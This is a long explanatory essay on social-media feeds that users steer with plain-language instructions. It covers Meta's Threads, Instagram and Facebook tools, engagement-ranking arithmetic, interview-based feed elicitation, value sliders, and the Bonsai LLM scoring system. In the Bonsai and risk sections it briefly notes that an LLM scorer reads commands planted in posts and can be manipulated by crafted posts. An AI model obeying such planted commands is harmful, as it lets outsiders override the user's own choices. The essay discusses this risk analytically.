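# Feeds ranked by plain-language user instructions and the risks they bring

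## How feeds are ranked, and where written instructions enter

A social media feed is a list of posts that software, called the ranker, chooses and orders for one person. The ranker works mostly from behaviour, using what someone has clicked, liked or kept watching to estimate what they will click, like or watch next. Since December 2025, Meta has added a second input to Instagram, Threads and Facebook. Users can write an instruction, a phrase or sentence in ordinary language about what the feed should or should not show. A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text to interpret and produce language, helps turn the instruction into a change in the feed. YouTube, Bluesky and OpenAI have tried versions of the same idea.

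An instruction such as "funny dog posts and Arsenal news, nothing distressing or political" settles almost none of the decisions needed to build a feed. The system has to find posts about dogs and Arsenal, many of them from accounts the user does not follow. It has to interpret Arsenal as the London football club rather than a store of weapons, and separate funny dogs from injured ones. A report on a striker's torn knee ligament is Arsenal news, but whether it is distressing depends on the reader. A fans' protest against the club's sponsor is arguably political. Someone also has to decide how many dog posts to show for each football story, how long the instruction applies, and what happens when the user stops scrolling to watch a political video anyway.

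### From a pool of posts to an ordered list

No platform can score every post for every user, so the system first collects a pool of candidates, typically hundreds or thousands of posts per user. Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system* describes this step as taking a portion of Instagram's public content that follows the company's quality and integrity rules. The system then uses signals, such as how the user has engaged with similar posts, and ranks posts higher the more valuable it predicts they will be to that user. According to Meta's *Facebook Reels AI system*, several machine learning models work together to deliver short videos on Facebook, including some from creators the viewer does not follow, and both the models and their inputs change frequently.

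"Value" needs a number before software can sort by it. The usual method is to predict each kind of engagement separately, multiply each prediction by a weight, and add the results:

score = (w₁ × p₁) + (w₂ × p₂) + … + (wₙ × pₙ)

Each p is the estimated probability that this user will take a certain action on this post, such as liking, replying to, sharing or hiding it. Each w is a weight that the company sets based on how much it values that action, and the weight for hiding or reporting a post is negative. The ranker computes the sum for every post in the pool and sorts the posts from highest to lowest. This is engagement ranking, which orders posts by the predicted chance that the user will click, like, reply, share or keep watching.

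Take two posts and three invented weights: 1 for a like, 15 for a reply and −30 for hiding the post.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of hiding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog falls off a sofa | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.20 + 0.15 − 0.15 = 0.20 |
| A row about a politician | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.010 | 0.05 + 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.65 |

The user is four times as likely to like the dog post as the political row, and half as likely to hide it. The political row still scores more than three times as high, because the weights make a reply worth fifteen likes. In a set of real weights that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

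After sorting, most platforms apply further rules, for example to avoid showing the same account many times in a row, and they add advertising.

### What people say and what they do

The political row came first in the example because of this person's habits, and it would do so even if they had told a friend that morning how tired they were of politics. Economists call what a person's behaviour suggests they want to see a revealed preference, and what the person says they want to see a stated preference. Engagement ranking relies almost wholly on revealed preferences, while a written instruction is a stated one.

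Meta sorts the signals in Facebook's main feed into explicit ones, such as liking, commenting or resharing, and implicit ones, such as viewing a post, but both kinds are behaviour rather than statements of what the user wants. A like is deliberate, but it may mean "this is good", "I support you" or "I saw this", and a reply may come from someone the post has enraged. The "Not interested" button comes closer to a statement, but a tap on it under a dog video doesn't show whether the viewer objects to dogs, the music or the creator.

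Users used to state their preferences mainly by following accounts, and those choices largely determined what could appear in their feeds. Following now has less influence. According to a statement in Civic Tech Field Guide's *Your Algorithm*, apparently by Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, the main feed on every major app now consists mostly of accounts the user never chose to follow. TikTok worked this way from the start. The statement dates the change to 2016 for YouTube and 2023 for X and Threads. Instagram changed gradually, adding recommendations at the end of the feed in 2020 and mixing them in a year later. The statement also acknowledges that people's sense of agency shrinks as software gets better at prediction. Written instructions restore some of the control that following used to give users, and they suit a feed made up mostly of accounts users don't follow.

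A user's stated wish may not be their true one. Someone who asks for no politics and then replies to every political post may be failing to keep a resolution, or may have written the instruction in a bad mood.

### Three places where an instruction can act

An instruction can change the gathering of posts, their scores, or the final order, and the choice affects what the user can get.

At the gathering stage, the system uses the instruction much as a search engine uses a query, and fetches posts about dogs and Arsenal that it would otherwise have passed over. Without this step an instruction can fail completely, because scoring cannot add Arsenal posts to a pool that has none. Two of the limits that Threads places on requests apply here. Connor Hayes, who runs the app, explained in Technology Magazine's *How Meta's Dear Algo Makes 'Your Algorithm Work For You'* that Threads rejects a request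 mainly when it asks for more of something the app does not allow or recommend, or when the app does not yet have enough posts on the subject. Excluding posts at this stage also takes the least computation, because a post that never enters the pool does not have to be scored. The drawback is that the user cannot notice a mistake, such as when a crude filter drops a post because it takes "Arsenal" plus "protest" for politics.

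At the scoring stage, the instruction adds one more term to the sum. A model rates how well each post fits the instruction, say from −1 for a post that breaks it to +1 for one that fits it. The ranker multiplies that rating by a control weight, which sets how much the instruction counts against predicted engagement. In the example, the dog's score becomes 0.20 plus the control weight, and the row's becomes 0.65 minus it. The row still leads by 0.55 to 0.30 at a control weight of 0.1, but the order flips at 0.225, and at 0.3 the dog leads by 0.50 to 0.35. Users could see the difference between these settings only in the feed itself. Even at 0.1, the dog would rise past posts unrelated to the instruction, so the feature would seem to have some effect.

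The last point at which a system can apply the instruction is after the ranker has narrowed the pool to a few dozen posts. With so few, a language model can read each post closely, remove the political ones, move posts about dogs up and alternate them with posts about football. But it can't bring back posts the ranker has already cut. If engagement scores have filled the top fifty places with political arguments, removing them leaves a short feed and perhaps no dogs. A system can also use the instruction at more than one stage, as in Bonsai, a research system that builds a whole feed from a written description.

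Meta has not explained which of these routes its products take. Instagram adds a label such as "From Running" to posts it recommends because of a user's listed interests, and Threads marks posts it shows because of a user's request. Both systems therefore track which interest or request led to each post. That would fit instructions that work at the gathering stage, but a scoring rule could produce the same labels.

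### The products and what they accept

Threads was the first of Meta's apps to act on requests written as sentences. The format came from users, who had been addressing joking pleas to the "dear threads algo" before the feature existed. According to Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026), a user writes "Dear Algo" in a public post, followed by what they want more or less of, and their feed adjusts for three days. Anyone who reposts the request also applies it to their own feed. Meta launched the feature in February 2026 in the United States, New Zealand, Australia and the United Kingdom. Hayes said that the feed should change shortly after approval, ideally within minutes, and that the three-day limit might change.

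In June, Threads added "Your Algo", which lets users make requests privately instead of announcing them to everyone. Ammon News' *Social media's next evolution*, a reprint of a TechCrunch article, reports that users can choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, and gives the example of asking for more baseball and less stressful news.

Instagram's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025) describes a tool called "Your Algorithm", which shows an AI-written summary of the topics the app thinks the user cares about and lets the user type in topics to see more or less of. It opened for Reels, Instagram's short videos, in December 2025, then spread to the Explore page in April 2026 and the main feed in June. A change made in one of these places now carries over to the others. Instagram gives no expiry date for a preference. Topics such as "dogs" and "Arsenal"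 are narrower than instructions, which can also describe a mood, such as "funny" or "nothing distressing". The tool did not yet offer moods when it reached the main feed, but EMARKETER's *Instagram’s Your Algorithm gives users more feed control, raising stakes for advertisers* quotes Mosseri as saying that users would in future be able to choose "moods, vibes, or content types".

Facebook followed on 13 October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls* that Facebook's version builds on an existing tool for adding and removing topics, with a new chatbot prompt where users can say what they like. The feature covers the main feed and Reels. When someone taps "Interested" or "Not interested" under a post, Facebook may now ask a follow-up question, which the user can answer in their own words. This partly makes up for how little the button conveys, since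 a viewer can explain that they disliked a video's music but not the dog in it. In its announcement, quoted by Sunil (2026) in *Meta launches ‘Your Algorithm’ on Facebook, giving users more control over recommendations*, Meta promises that recommendations adapt within the same session. According to 24matins' *L’algorithme de Facebook va désormais écouter vos consignes* (2026), Instagram and Threads already had the feature, so by mid-October all three apps had some form of it.

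The record is less complete outside Meta. In November 2025, YouTube began testing "Your Custom Feed", a home page option that takes a typed prompt. Elon Musk, who owns X, promised in September 2025 that users would be able to adjust their feeds by the end of that year by asking Grok, the chatbot made by his company xAI. X did release the source code of its main feed in January 2026, and PPC Land, a trade publication on digital advertising, describes a system that distributes posts according to predicted engagement.

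Since 2023, Bluesky, a smaller network, has let outside developers write their own rankers, called custom feeds, which any user can subscribe to. In March 2026 it presented Attie, an AI assistant that builds a custom feed from a description, so users can create one without programming. OpenAI's video app Sora launched in September 2025 with an instructable feed. OpenAI called this "steerable ranking", a useful term for any ranking that users can change directly through instructions, sliders or other settings. In March 2026 the company announced that it was closing the app.

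| Product | Date and stage | What it accepts | How long a request lasts | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threads "Dear Algo" | February 2026, four countries at launch | A public post that begins "Dear Algo" | Three days | Everyone |
| Threads "Your Algo" | June 2026 | A private request for more or less of a topic | One, three or seven days | The user and Meta |
| Instagram "Your Algorithm" | December 2025 (Reels) to June 2026 (main feed) | Typed topics | No limit stated | The user and Meta, unless the user shares the list |
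| Facebook "Your Algorithm" | October 2026, still rolling out | Topics, and wishes in the user's own words | No limit stated | The user and Meta |
| YouTube "Your Custom Feed" | November 2025, as a test | A typed prompt | No limit stated | The user and YouTube |
| X, through Grok | September 2025, as a promise | Requests to the chatbot | Not announced | Not announced |
| Bluesky custom feeds and Attie | May 2023 and March 2026 | A developer's code; in Attie, a description | As long as the user keeps the feed | Custom feeds are open to all |
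| OpenAI's Sora | September 2025; closure announced March 2026 | Instructions in ordinary language | No limit stated | The user and OpenAI |

Users can steer a feed's ranking without a language model. TikTok has had sliders since 2024 for broad subjects such as sports, humour and current affairs. In 2025 it added keyword filters that also catch related words, so blocking "remodeling" also blocks "renovation". Meta's older switches, listed in its *User Control* from March 2026, include a setting for political recommendations, another for sensitive material such as graphic images or nudity, a list of hidden words and a 30-day pause on suggested posts. With these controls, a patient user could reproduce a fair part of the dog-and-Arsenal instruction. Written instructions save people from searching through menus and can express things that no switch covers.

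Instagram seems to think that too few people will look for the box. In June 2026 Mosseri showed prototypes that would open "Your Algorithm" with a pull-down gesture in the feed or a swipe on a Reel (The Next Web, *Instagram wants to make algorithm customisation a core part of the app*, 2026). He cautioned that some of these ideas "might not work", according to Net Influencer. The Next Web also noted that users were still asking for a chronological feed of the people they follow. Meta's list of controls already includes one. The request suggests that some users want less ranking altogether, which they can't get by giving a ranker instructions.

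### What the companies have not disclosed

Time limits suit some requests better than others. Three days of extra Arsenal posts is about right for a cup final, but three days is far too short for someone who has just lost a parent and wants to see nothing distressing. PPC Land pointed out that users with a lasting interest would have to repeat their request every 72 hours. Hayes said that if users engage heavily with the posts a request brings, that should "teach the main algo" to keep showing them after the request expires, which would turn a stated preference into a revealed one. This seems to favor requests for more of a topic. A request for more football produces posts that users can click on, but it is not clear what the main ranker could learn from a request for less politics, which mostly removes posts.

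The most important missing fact is the control weight, meaning how much a user's request counts against other signals. When Dear Algo launched, PPC Land reported that Meta had not disclosed this weight, whether several requests from one person combine or override each other, or whether requests feed into long-term profiles or ad targeting. The Facebook launch eight months later left the same gap. Postoria's *Facebook's Your Algorithm* (2026), a guide for brands from a company that sells social media tools, found no public formula for weighting these preferences and no schedule by country. It also stressed that Facebook uses the preferences alongside viewing and engagement signals rather than in place of them.

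An instruction on these apps is an adjustment to engagement ranking, and the companies have a commercial reason to keep it that way. According to the TechCrunch article, customisable feeds are a way for platforms to boost engagement. PPC Land reports that improvements to Meta's recommendation systems raised time spent by 5% on Facebook and 6% on Instagram in the second quarter of 2025. This doesn't mean that Meta ignores instructions. A feed that gives people what they ask for may well keep them longer, in which case the company's interest and the user's wish agree. Where they conflict, the control weight determines which prevails, and Meta's launch announcements for Threads and Instagram don't include a figure for how much a request changes a feed.

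Putting written instructions into such a system creates four risks. The ranker may misinterpret an instruction, for example by taking "nothing distressing" to rule out every injury report from Arsenal. People may ask for less of whatever unsettles them until they have built themselves a filter bubble, a feed narrowed towards what they already like or believe. Outsiders may manipulate the ranking by writing posts that the language model wrongly classifies as matching the instruction. Finally, users may have only the appearance of control if the company gives their instructions so little weight that predicted engagement determines the ranking whenever the two conflict.

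## Helping people say what they want from a feed

An instruction can fail whatever ranker is used, because people leave out things they care about. The dog-and-Arsenal instruction is better than most, since it includes two topics, a mood and two exclusions. But it doesn't show whether the writer wants match reports or transfer gossip, whether sarcasm counts as funny, or how to treat a very funny dog post that is also political.

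In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) use the term "articulation gap" for the difficulty people have in describing the feed they want, because they don't foresee many of the decisions it involves. They point to two findings from psychology. People tend to believe they understand something well until they have to explain it step by step. People also plan for the ideal case, so someone describing a feed pictures the posts they would enjoy and forgets the adverts, spoilers and posts about sick pets that come with them. Users have also learned from existing platforms that feeds run on topics, keywords and popularity, so they describe topics. The examples in Meta's launch notice for Dear Algo are also topic requests: more posts during a live NBA game and fewer about a TV show the user hasn't caught up on.

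Participants left out details that look obvious in hindsight. One asked for live game updates, scores and trade rumours without naming a sport, and got a feed mostly about soccer when they wanted American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts. Another asked for news of "my community" but didn't say where it was. A third wrote only the names of two teams, leaving out that they considered factual updates essential and didn't want other fans' opinions. In each case, one question was enough to get the missing information.

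### An interview in three stages

Librarians handle this problem with a reference interview, in which they treat a visitor's first request as provisional and ask questions until they know what the visitor needs. Popowski and colleagues used GPT-5, an OpenAI language model, as the interviewer. The user first writes a description of the feed. The model then asks one question at a time, each answerable in a sentence or two and usually with examples to choose from. The researchers prompted it to aim for two or three questions per stage, to make clear that having no preference is fine, and not to suggest content that rarely appears on Bluesky.

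In the first stage, the model's questions cover what a post should do for the reader, such as inform, amuse or calm them, and how they want to feel while scrolling. The Arsenal fan might want to keep up with results or enjoy the talk around them, and each would need a different feed. These questions come first because the answers help the model choose better questions and examples later.

The next questions are about relevance. They cover which subtopics to favour, which related subjects to include, and which subjects would spoil the feed even though they seem to belong there. A person who likes science may want astronomy but not human biology. The model might ask the Arsenal fan about the women's team, rival clubs and injuries.

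The third stage deals with quality: tone, framing, depth and evidence. In one interview about food posts, the model asked how sharp the snark should be, from light teasing to "full-on spicy takes".

After each answer, the user marks it as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. A separate prompt then checks whether the answers so far meet the goals of the stage. If they do, or if the user repeatedly has no preference, the interview moves on. At the end, the user can add or correct anything, and the model writes a specification, a much longer instruction that the user can still edit.

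One participant began with two sentences asking for unbiased, reliable news. The table shows paraphrases of both those sentences and the specification that came out of the interview, side by side.

| | What the participant wrote first | What the specification contained |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Unbiased news they can rely on | Reliable information about the United States, without partisanship |
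| Scope | Not stated | Politics, courts, science and health; foreign events when they clearly affect the US |
| Form | Well-sourced stories | Two to four sentences of verified fact, brief background, one or two key details, a link to a reputable source |
| Tone | Not stated, beyond "unbiased" | Calm, with urgency only where the evidence is strong |
| Exclusions | Fakes and misrepresentations | Also rumours presented as fact, and opinion with no reporting behind it |
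| Faults to mark down | Not stated | Missing links, sensational wording, capital letters, jargon, too many statistics |
| Priorities | Not stated | Score bands, from 0.8–1.0 for the best posts down to 0 for posts to avoid |

The score bands make the specification less strict than its length suggests. For example, an accurate summary that names its source but has no link scores between 0.3 and 0.5 instead of disappearing from the feed.

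Some of this detail may have come from the model. Participants frequently echoed the interviewer's suggestions, and some copied and pasted them. Popowski and colleagues accept that people form part of their preferences during the conversation, and recommend presenting suggestions as provisional. This seems to me the main worry about moving the method from a university to a platform, because whoever writes the interviewer's prompts also influences what people ask for.

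### The experiment with 400 people

Popowski and colleagues recruited 400 people in the United States who used X regularly, and paid each of them $11 for about 40 minutes. Everyone first described a feed in a nearly blank box, as a baseline. The researchers then randomly assigned each person to one of two second attempts. One group went through the interview. The other wrote a new description by hand, with written advice to consider the feed's purpose, its topics, how they wanted to feel, and what to prioritise or avoid. This structured-writing group served as a control, because a second attempt might be better than the first even without an interview, and the list of themes alone might account for any improvement.

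The system built two feeds for each person from up to 20,000 real Bluesky posts. Participants saw the feeds side by side in random order, rated the top twenty posts in each, and chose between the two feeds.

Of the people interviewed, 48% preferred the feed the interview produced, 23% were neutral and 29% preferred the baseline. In the structured-writing group, 33% preferred their second feed, 28% preferred their first and 37% had no preference, which is no significant gain. Many in that group had barely changed their text and got two feeds with many of the same posts. The interview group's preference for the second feed was significantly stronger than the writing group's, though not by a wide margin (p = 0.028, meaning that a gap this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if the methods were equally good).

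Ratings of individual posts moved in the same direction. Participants liked 56% of the posts in the interview feeds, compared with 50% in the baseline feeds, and disliked 22%, compared with 28%. In a feed of twenty posts, that is about one more post they liked and one fewer they disliked. Structured writing again produced no reliable change.

Oddly, people who had been interviewed rated their baseline posts lower than people in the writing group rated theirs. Popowski and colleagues suggest that the interview made participants more exacting. A simpler possible explanation is that the baseline looked worse beside a better feed, since participants rated both in the same sitting.

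The interview took longer than structured writing but did not feel harder. On a standard workload questionnaire with scales from 0 to 20, the two groups reported about the same mental demand and effort. The writing group felt more time pressure (3.9 against 2.8) and more frustration (4.0 against 3.4), and rated their own success lower (15.1 against 17.1). One of them feared "getting it wrong somehow". Most complaints about the interview concerned how slowly the model replied.

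All of this happened in one paid session, so nobody knows whether participants would still have liked the feed from the interview a month later. They may also have guessed which feed it was and favoured it because they had put work into it.

### Why longer specifications sometimes lost

Nearly three in ten interviewed participants preferred the feed from their own first attempt to the one from the interview. Some found the interview feed repetitive and the first one broader. A Star Wars fan asked for Star Wars in both the short and long descriptions but got more of it from the short one.

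Part of the trouble was that the system had only 20,000 posts to choose from, and each added requirement shrinks the set that qualifies. When few posts fit, the top twenty fill up with poor matches, and a few participants got completely blank feeds. The interviewer had no information about which posts were available, so it could help someone describe in detail a kind of post that the collection didn't contain.

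The other cause was priority, which showed most clearly in an earlier trial with 102 people. Participants preferred the interview feed 40% to 38%, no real advantage, even though they liked more of its individual posts (67% against 60%). One participant had asked for positive posts that would help them enjoy life and learn. The interview turned to fashion and produced a specification of about 170 words, much of it about high-fashion ateliers. The participant preferred the baseline because it had more positive posts.

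Adding detail to a user's instruction can make the feed worse if the model gives every requirement equal weight. When a user asks only for "positive" posts, that requirement determines the whole ranking. Suppose an interview then adds five requirements about fashion, and the user approves them all. If the model weights all six equally, a gloomy post about an atelier that meets the five fashion requirements will rank above a cheerful post about a neighbour's garden, which meets only the original one.

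After this trial, Popowski and colleagues added the step in which users mark each preference as mildly preferred, preferred or essential. The final specification groups the essential points together and uses the minor ones only to sort posts that already qualify. They also used new prompts to steer the interviewer away from rare content and excessive detail. The result improved from 40–38 to 48–29, but the improvement can't be attributed to the importance ratings alone, because several things changed at once and the participants were different people.

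Three levels of importance are still too crude for a user to say that humour is essential except in posts about injuries. Popowski and colleagues name priorities as one of the system's major remaining weaknesses. Noisy evidence from the early trial also suggests that the interview helps most when the first description is vague. People who had already listed their favourite subjects and comedians had less to gain. Many of those who liked the result had been good at telling the interviewer when they didn't care about a question.

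### Sentences and sliders

Sliders avoid the priority problem because the user sets the weights directly. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) built a feed with 19 sliders, one for each value in a widely used theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. The values include caring, tradition, achievement, pleasure and tolerance. A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6, and the user sets each slider between −1 and 1. To score a post, the system multiplies each value rating by its slider setting and adds the results. Engagement ranking also uses a weighted sum, but of predicted actions instead of value ratings.

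A user who wants a gentle feed with nothing distressing might set the slider for caring to 1 and the slider for pleasure to 0.5. A post about a dog falling off a sofa, rated 0 for caring and 6 for pleasure, would score 3. An appeal for an injured dog, rated 5 for caring and 0 for pleasure, would score 5 and rank higher, even though the user asked for nothing distressing. (These ratings are invented.) There is no slider for distress, or for specific topics such as dogs or Arsenal.

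The two studies tested whether people could recognise a feed ranked by their values. In the first, 141 participants filled in a questionnaire about their values and then saw pairs of feeds made from their own X posts, one in X's order and one ranked by a single value they held strongly. They picked the value-ranked feed in 76.1% of trials, where guessing would give 50%. They recognised feeds ranked by caring about 90% of the time, but did no better than chance when the value was not upsetting other people.

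In the second study, 250 participants set the sliders themselves. They later recognised their feed 72.6% of the time if they had moved one slider and 61.5% of the time if they had moved more than one. Moving still more sliders made little further difference, and participants given more sliders did not report significantly more effort. Among those who could use all 19, the new order was almost unrelated to X's (an average rank correlation of 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). A user can therefore rearrange a feed almost completely and still have trouble recognising it. Neither study measured whether people preferred the result, so these figures can't be compared with the 48% for the interview.

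Written instructions can name a topic, a genre or a condition. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues give the example of a user who wants caring and social stability to count only in political posts, a preference that independent sliders cannot express. But written instructions express degree poorly. A model given "a bit less football" has to estimate how much less the user wants.

People also differ in which they mind more, setting numbers or finding words. In *PILOT*, Goyal, Choi and Chandrasekharan (2025) had ten people try three versions of a feed editor for Bluesky. The simplest had buttons under each post, the next added filters, written requests and a visible list of preferences, and the fullest also had numerical weights, matching by meaning and explanations. One participant called the weights random and wanted the system to set them. Another missed the weights more than any other feature, because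 pressing plus or minus was easier than "coming up with a word". Goyal and colleagues describe this as a choice between arithmetic and articulation.

A third approach is to let people point to what they want more or less of in a post. The fullest version of PILOT labelled each post with its topics. One participant found a post labelled with both Elon Musk and podcasts, and wanted more of one and less of the other. When another participant used a plain "rarely show" button on posts in a language they couldn't read, the system inferred that they disliked art and design.

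None of these controls let people describe the feed as a whole. Six of the ten wanted more variety, more balance or a few unfamiliar posts, and one wanted about a tenth of the feed to be chosen without regard to their preferences. A user can write such a wish in a sentence, but a system that scores each post alone cannot act on it. The interview system had the same limit.

### Whether people will use the controls

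The participants in these studies had all agreed to spend time working on a feed, unlike most users of a platform, and the industry's experience with settings is discouraging. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham et al., 2024) collects evidence from a workshop with people from several platforms. Apart from following accounts, at most a few percent of users used ranking controls. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% chose to do so. When Meta hid the number by default, 35% left it hidden. Between 1% and 10% of Twitter's users had switched off its algorithmic feed by 2022.

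The workshop also discussed written instructions. Some participants thought a language model could help, because people's wishes are too varied for a fixed menu. Others doubted that users who ignore a simple button would write full sentences.

There seems to be no public figure for how many people use any of the new products, though these should by now have shown whether people will write requests for their feeds. Threads had 500 million monthly users when it introduced Your Algo, according to WebWire's *New Features to Celebrate 500 Million Monthly Users on Threads*, a copy of Meta's announcement. If 2% of them wrote a request, that would be ten million people, but still too few for a feature meant for everyone to count as a success.

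Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are content with their feeds. In *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025), participants described deliberately lingering over posts, following accounts to shape the feed, and even talking loudly about a subject in the hope that the app would overhear. Twelve had stopped using a platform or switched to another when its recommendations became stale or repetitive. In *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?*, Slachmuijlder describes a case from a 2023 Panoptykon Foundation report in which a Facebook user with health anxiety asked for less distressing medical content more than 100 times and kept receiving it. Slachmuijlder also cites studies in which people with better controls felt more satisfied. These findings suggest that better controls help the people who use them, but they don't show how many others would use them.

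Some users may not use the control because it can't do what they want. Bell (2026), in *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*, pointed out that Instagram's tool doesn't let users ask for more posts from accounts they already follow. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, made a similar complaint about Instagram's June prototypes.

I think the sceptics are right about the blank box but too pessimistic about the rest. Making controls more visible helps a great deal. One platform at the 2024 workshop had increased the use of its controls up to tenfold, and platforms had tried methods including prompts during a session and buttons on each post. Feedback from a few users can also improve the feed for many. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on taps such as the "X" in the corner of a post and used its predictions in ranking, which cut the prevalence of viral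 inflammatory content by 8–10%.

In the PILOT sessions, where every control was available, nine of the ten participants used the buttons under posts and only four wrote a request, because the others had already built what they wanted by other means. Five felt that curating conflicted with their reasons for opening a feed, and Bonsai's users similarly found building a feed more work than scrolling through one. Seven expected to press buttons constantly but look at their list of preferences only every week or two. One would put a lot of effort into a feed of research papers but very little into one about travel or food. These findings suggest that, for all but the most committed users, a few questions asked when they set up a feed or have just complained about a post are more likely to work than a process modelled on a forty-minute study session.

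### A procedure for eliciting an instruction

Nobody has tested the following sequence as a whole. It uses the parts of these studies that worked and adds fixes for the parts that didn't.

1. Start from a rough sentence or from a post the user has just reacted to, and state early what the system can't do, such as favour particular friends. This step has failed if people open the box and leave without writing, or ask for something the system has to refuse.

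2. Ask what the feed is for before asking about topics. If the answer would suit any feed ("to be entertained"), ask once more with two contrasting examples.

3. Find the edges of each topic: one neighbouring subject to let in and one to keep out. The sign of failure is a feed on the right subject that the user keeps correcting, like the soccer posts sent to the American football fan.

4. Ask about tone and form, always with "no preference" among the options. Answers that repeat the suggestions word for word are a warning that the model is writing the instruction. Several "no preference" answers in a row mean it is time to stop.

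5. Make the user choose between wishes. Show two posts that each satisfy a different one, and ask which should come first. If the user has marked everything as essential, the system still has no priorities to work with.

6. Before applying the instruction, show it back in a few lines, with a count of recent posts that fit. In PILOT, a request for academic papers came back as the keyword "academic", and the participant saw at once that the system had only rephrased it. A count near zero means the instruction is too narrow for the stock of posts.

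7. Apply it immediately, keep an undo button in view, and ask again after a week or two. Six of PILOT's ten participants noticed problems by reading the feed, and what they noticed was overshoot, such as a few approving taps on food posts that turned the whole feed into food. The step has failed if the user can't tell the new feed from the old one, or keeps adding rules without removing any.

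## Turning an instruction into a ranking

The interview by Popowski and colleagues produces a long specification, but even that is prose, and a ranker needs numbers to sort by. A language model can supply them by scoring every post against the instruction, by translating the instruction into rules that ordinary software applies, or by producing scores that a much cheaper model is trained to imitate. The choice largely determines how much a feed costs to run and how easily a user can find out why it went wrong.

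### Scoring every post

The simplest design, pointwise scoring, puts the instruction and a single post into a prompt and asks the model for a rating. In listwise scoring, the model compares several posts in one prompt. *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2026) used pointwise scoring in a system that builds Bluesky feeds in four stages: planning, sourcing, curating and ranking.

In the planning stage, GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, turns the user's description into suggested sources and a list of preferences. It generates five to eight single-word search terms and looks for them in the titles and descriptions of 1,277 existing feeds, 205 starter packs (ready-made sets of accounts) and 300 lists. For the dog-and-Arsenal instruction, the terms might include "dogs", "funny", "Arsenal" and "football". Each preference gets one of four levels: strongly prefer, prefer, show less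 often or never show. The user can change any of this before the system collects any posts.

The sourcing stage takes up to 100 posts from each source, none more than 96 hours old, and then checks for new ones every 30 minutes. In the curating stage, GPT-4o rates each post, including its pictures, from 0 to 10. Posts that fit something the user strongly prefers get 8 to 10, and those that fit something they prefer get 5 to 7. Posts the user neither asked for nor ruled out get 3 or 4, those they want less often get 1 or 2, and those that score 0 are removed. Because the model reads the full text of every post, it also reads any commands someone has planted there.

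### Ranking by places instead of points

By the last stage, each post has a relevance score out of ten, an age in hours and some number of likes, reposts and replies. Adding these up directly would let whichever has the largest numbers dominate. El Malki and colleagues instead use a weighted Borda count, which comes from a voting method that awards points for a candidate's place on each ballot. The system sorts the posts by relevance, then by recency, then by popularity, and notes each post's place in each list. It multiplies each place by a weight and adds the results:

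total = (w₁ × relevance place) + (w₂ × recency place) + (w₃ × popularity place)

The weights for relevance, recency and popularity add up to 1, and the post with the lowest total comes first. Popularity is likes plus three times the reposts plus twice the replies. Users set the weights by choosing a preset. Focused favours relevance, Fresh favours recency, Trending favours popularity, and Balanced weights all three equally.

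The table shows the Balanced preset applied to three invented posts. The user has asked to see politics less often, and the model has let through a post about a fans' protest, giving it a score of 2.

| Post | Relevance | Age | Popularity | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog falls off a sofa | 9 (1st) | 5 hours (3rd) | 40 + 3×5 + 2×2 = 59 (2nd) | (1 + 3 + 2) ÷ 3 = 2.00 |
| Arsenal announce their team | 8 (2nd) | 2 hours (2nd) | 30 + 3×4 + 2×3 = 48 (3rd) | (2 + 2 + 3) ÷ 3 = 2.33 |
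| Fans protest against the sponsor | 2 (3rd) | 1 hour (1st) | 200 + 3×60 + 2×90 = 560 (1st) | (3 + 1 + 1) ÷ 3 = 1.67 |

The protest tops the feed, although it is the one post the user wanted less of, because it is new and many other people have reacted to it. If the user puts more weight on relevance and splits the rest evenly, the dog overtakes the protest once relevance has a weight of about 0.43, and the team news overtakes it at 0.6. A user who picked Balanced because it sounded sensible could not have guessed this.

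Counting places ignores the size of the gaps between scores. The gap between 9 for the dog and 8 for the team news counts as one place, and so does the gap between 8 and 2. The advantage is that a post with a million likes gains no more from them than a post that is only narrowly the most popular.

The published pseudocode also ranks recency and popularity among all the posts collected, but relevance only among those the model kept. If the model keeps 100 posts out of 1,000, relevance ranks run from 1 to 100 while recency and popularity ranks can run to 1,000, so a "balanced" feed gives relevance far less than a third of the influence. Ranking only the kept posts on all three measures would fix this.

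### How well Bonsai followed its instructions

To check the results, El Malki and colleagues had seven annotators each judge 60 posts. The posts came from 14 feeds that participants had built. The annotators rated 70% of the posts relevant, including 26% they rated perfectly relevant. They rated 16% not relevant and said that another 7% should have been excluded under the feed's instructions. An eighth annotator largely agreed with these ratings. However, the people who wrote the instructions did not judge the posts, and the study did not include an ordinary Bluesky feed for comparison.

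Some of the irrelevant posts may have been included on purpose. In the scoring prompt, El Malki and colleagues told GPT-4o to include neutral posts liberally because "neutral content helps prevent echo chambers", and to give a score of 3 when in doubt. They also told it that the user wants a diverse feed that goes beyond their stated preferences. No user had written that, and 16 of the 36 feeds that participants built were for a single topic or hobby. The aim is defensible, but the settings did not let users edit this text. The Balanced preset adds to the problem because it can rank a neutral post at the top if the post is new and popular.

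The 15 participants, 14 of them academics, used their feeds for a median of 11 days. Four put in extra work and thought it was worthwhile. Five kept their first feed with few changes. The other six found their first feed inadequate and either stopped using it or built another.

Participants praised filtering most. One had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky and still saw politics, but Bonsai let them read researchers' posts about their work without those researchers' political posts. Another appreciated being able to like and reply to posts without worrying about the effect on future recommendations, since Bonsai ignores the user's own behaviour. This was a drawback for a participant who wanted the feed to learn from what they did on Bluesky, and who admitted to wanting more control while continuing "to be lazy in my social media experience".

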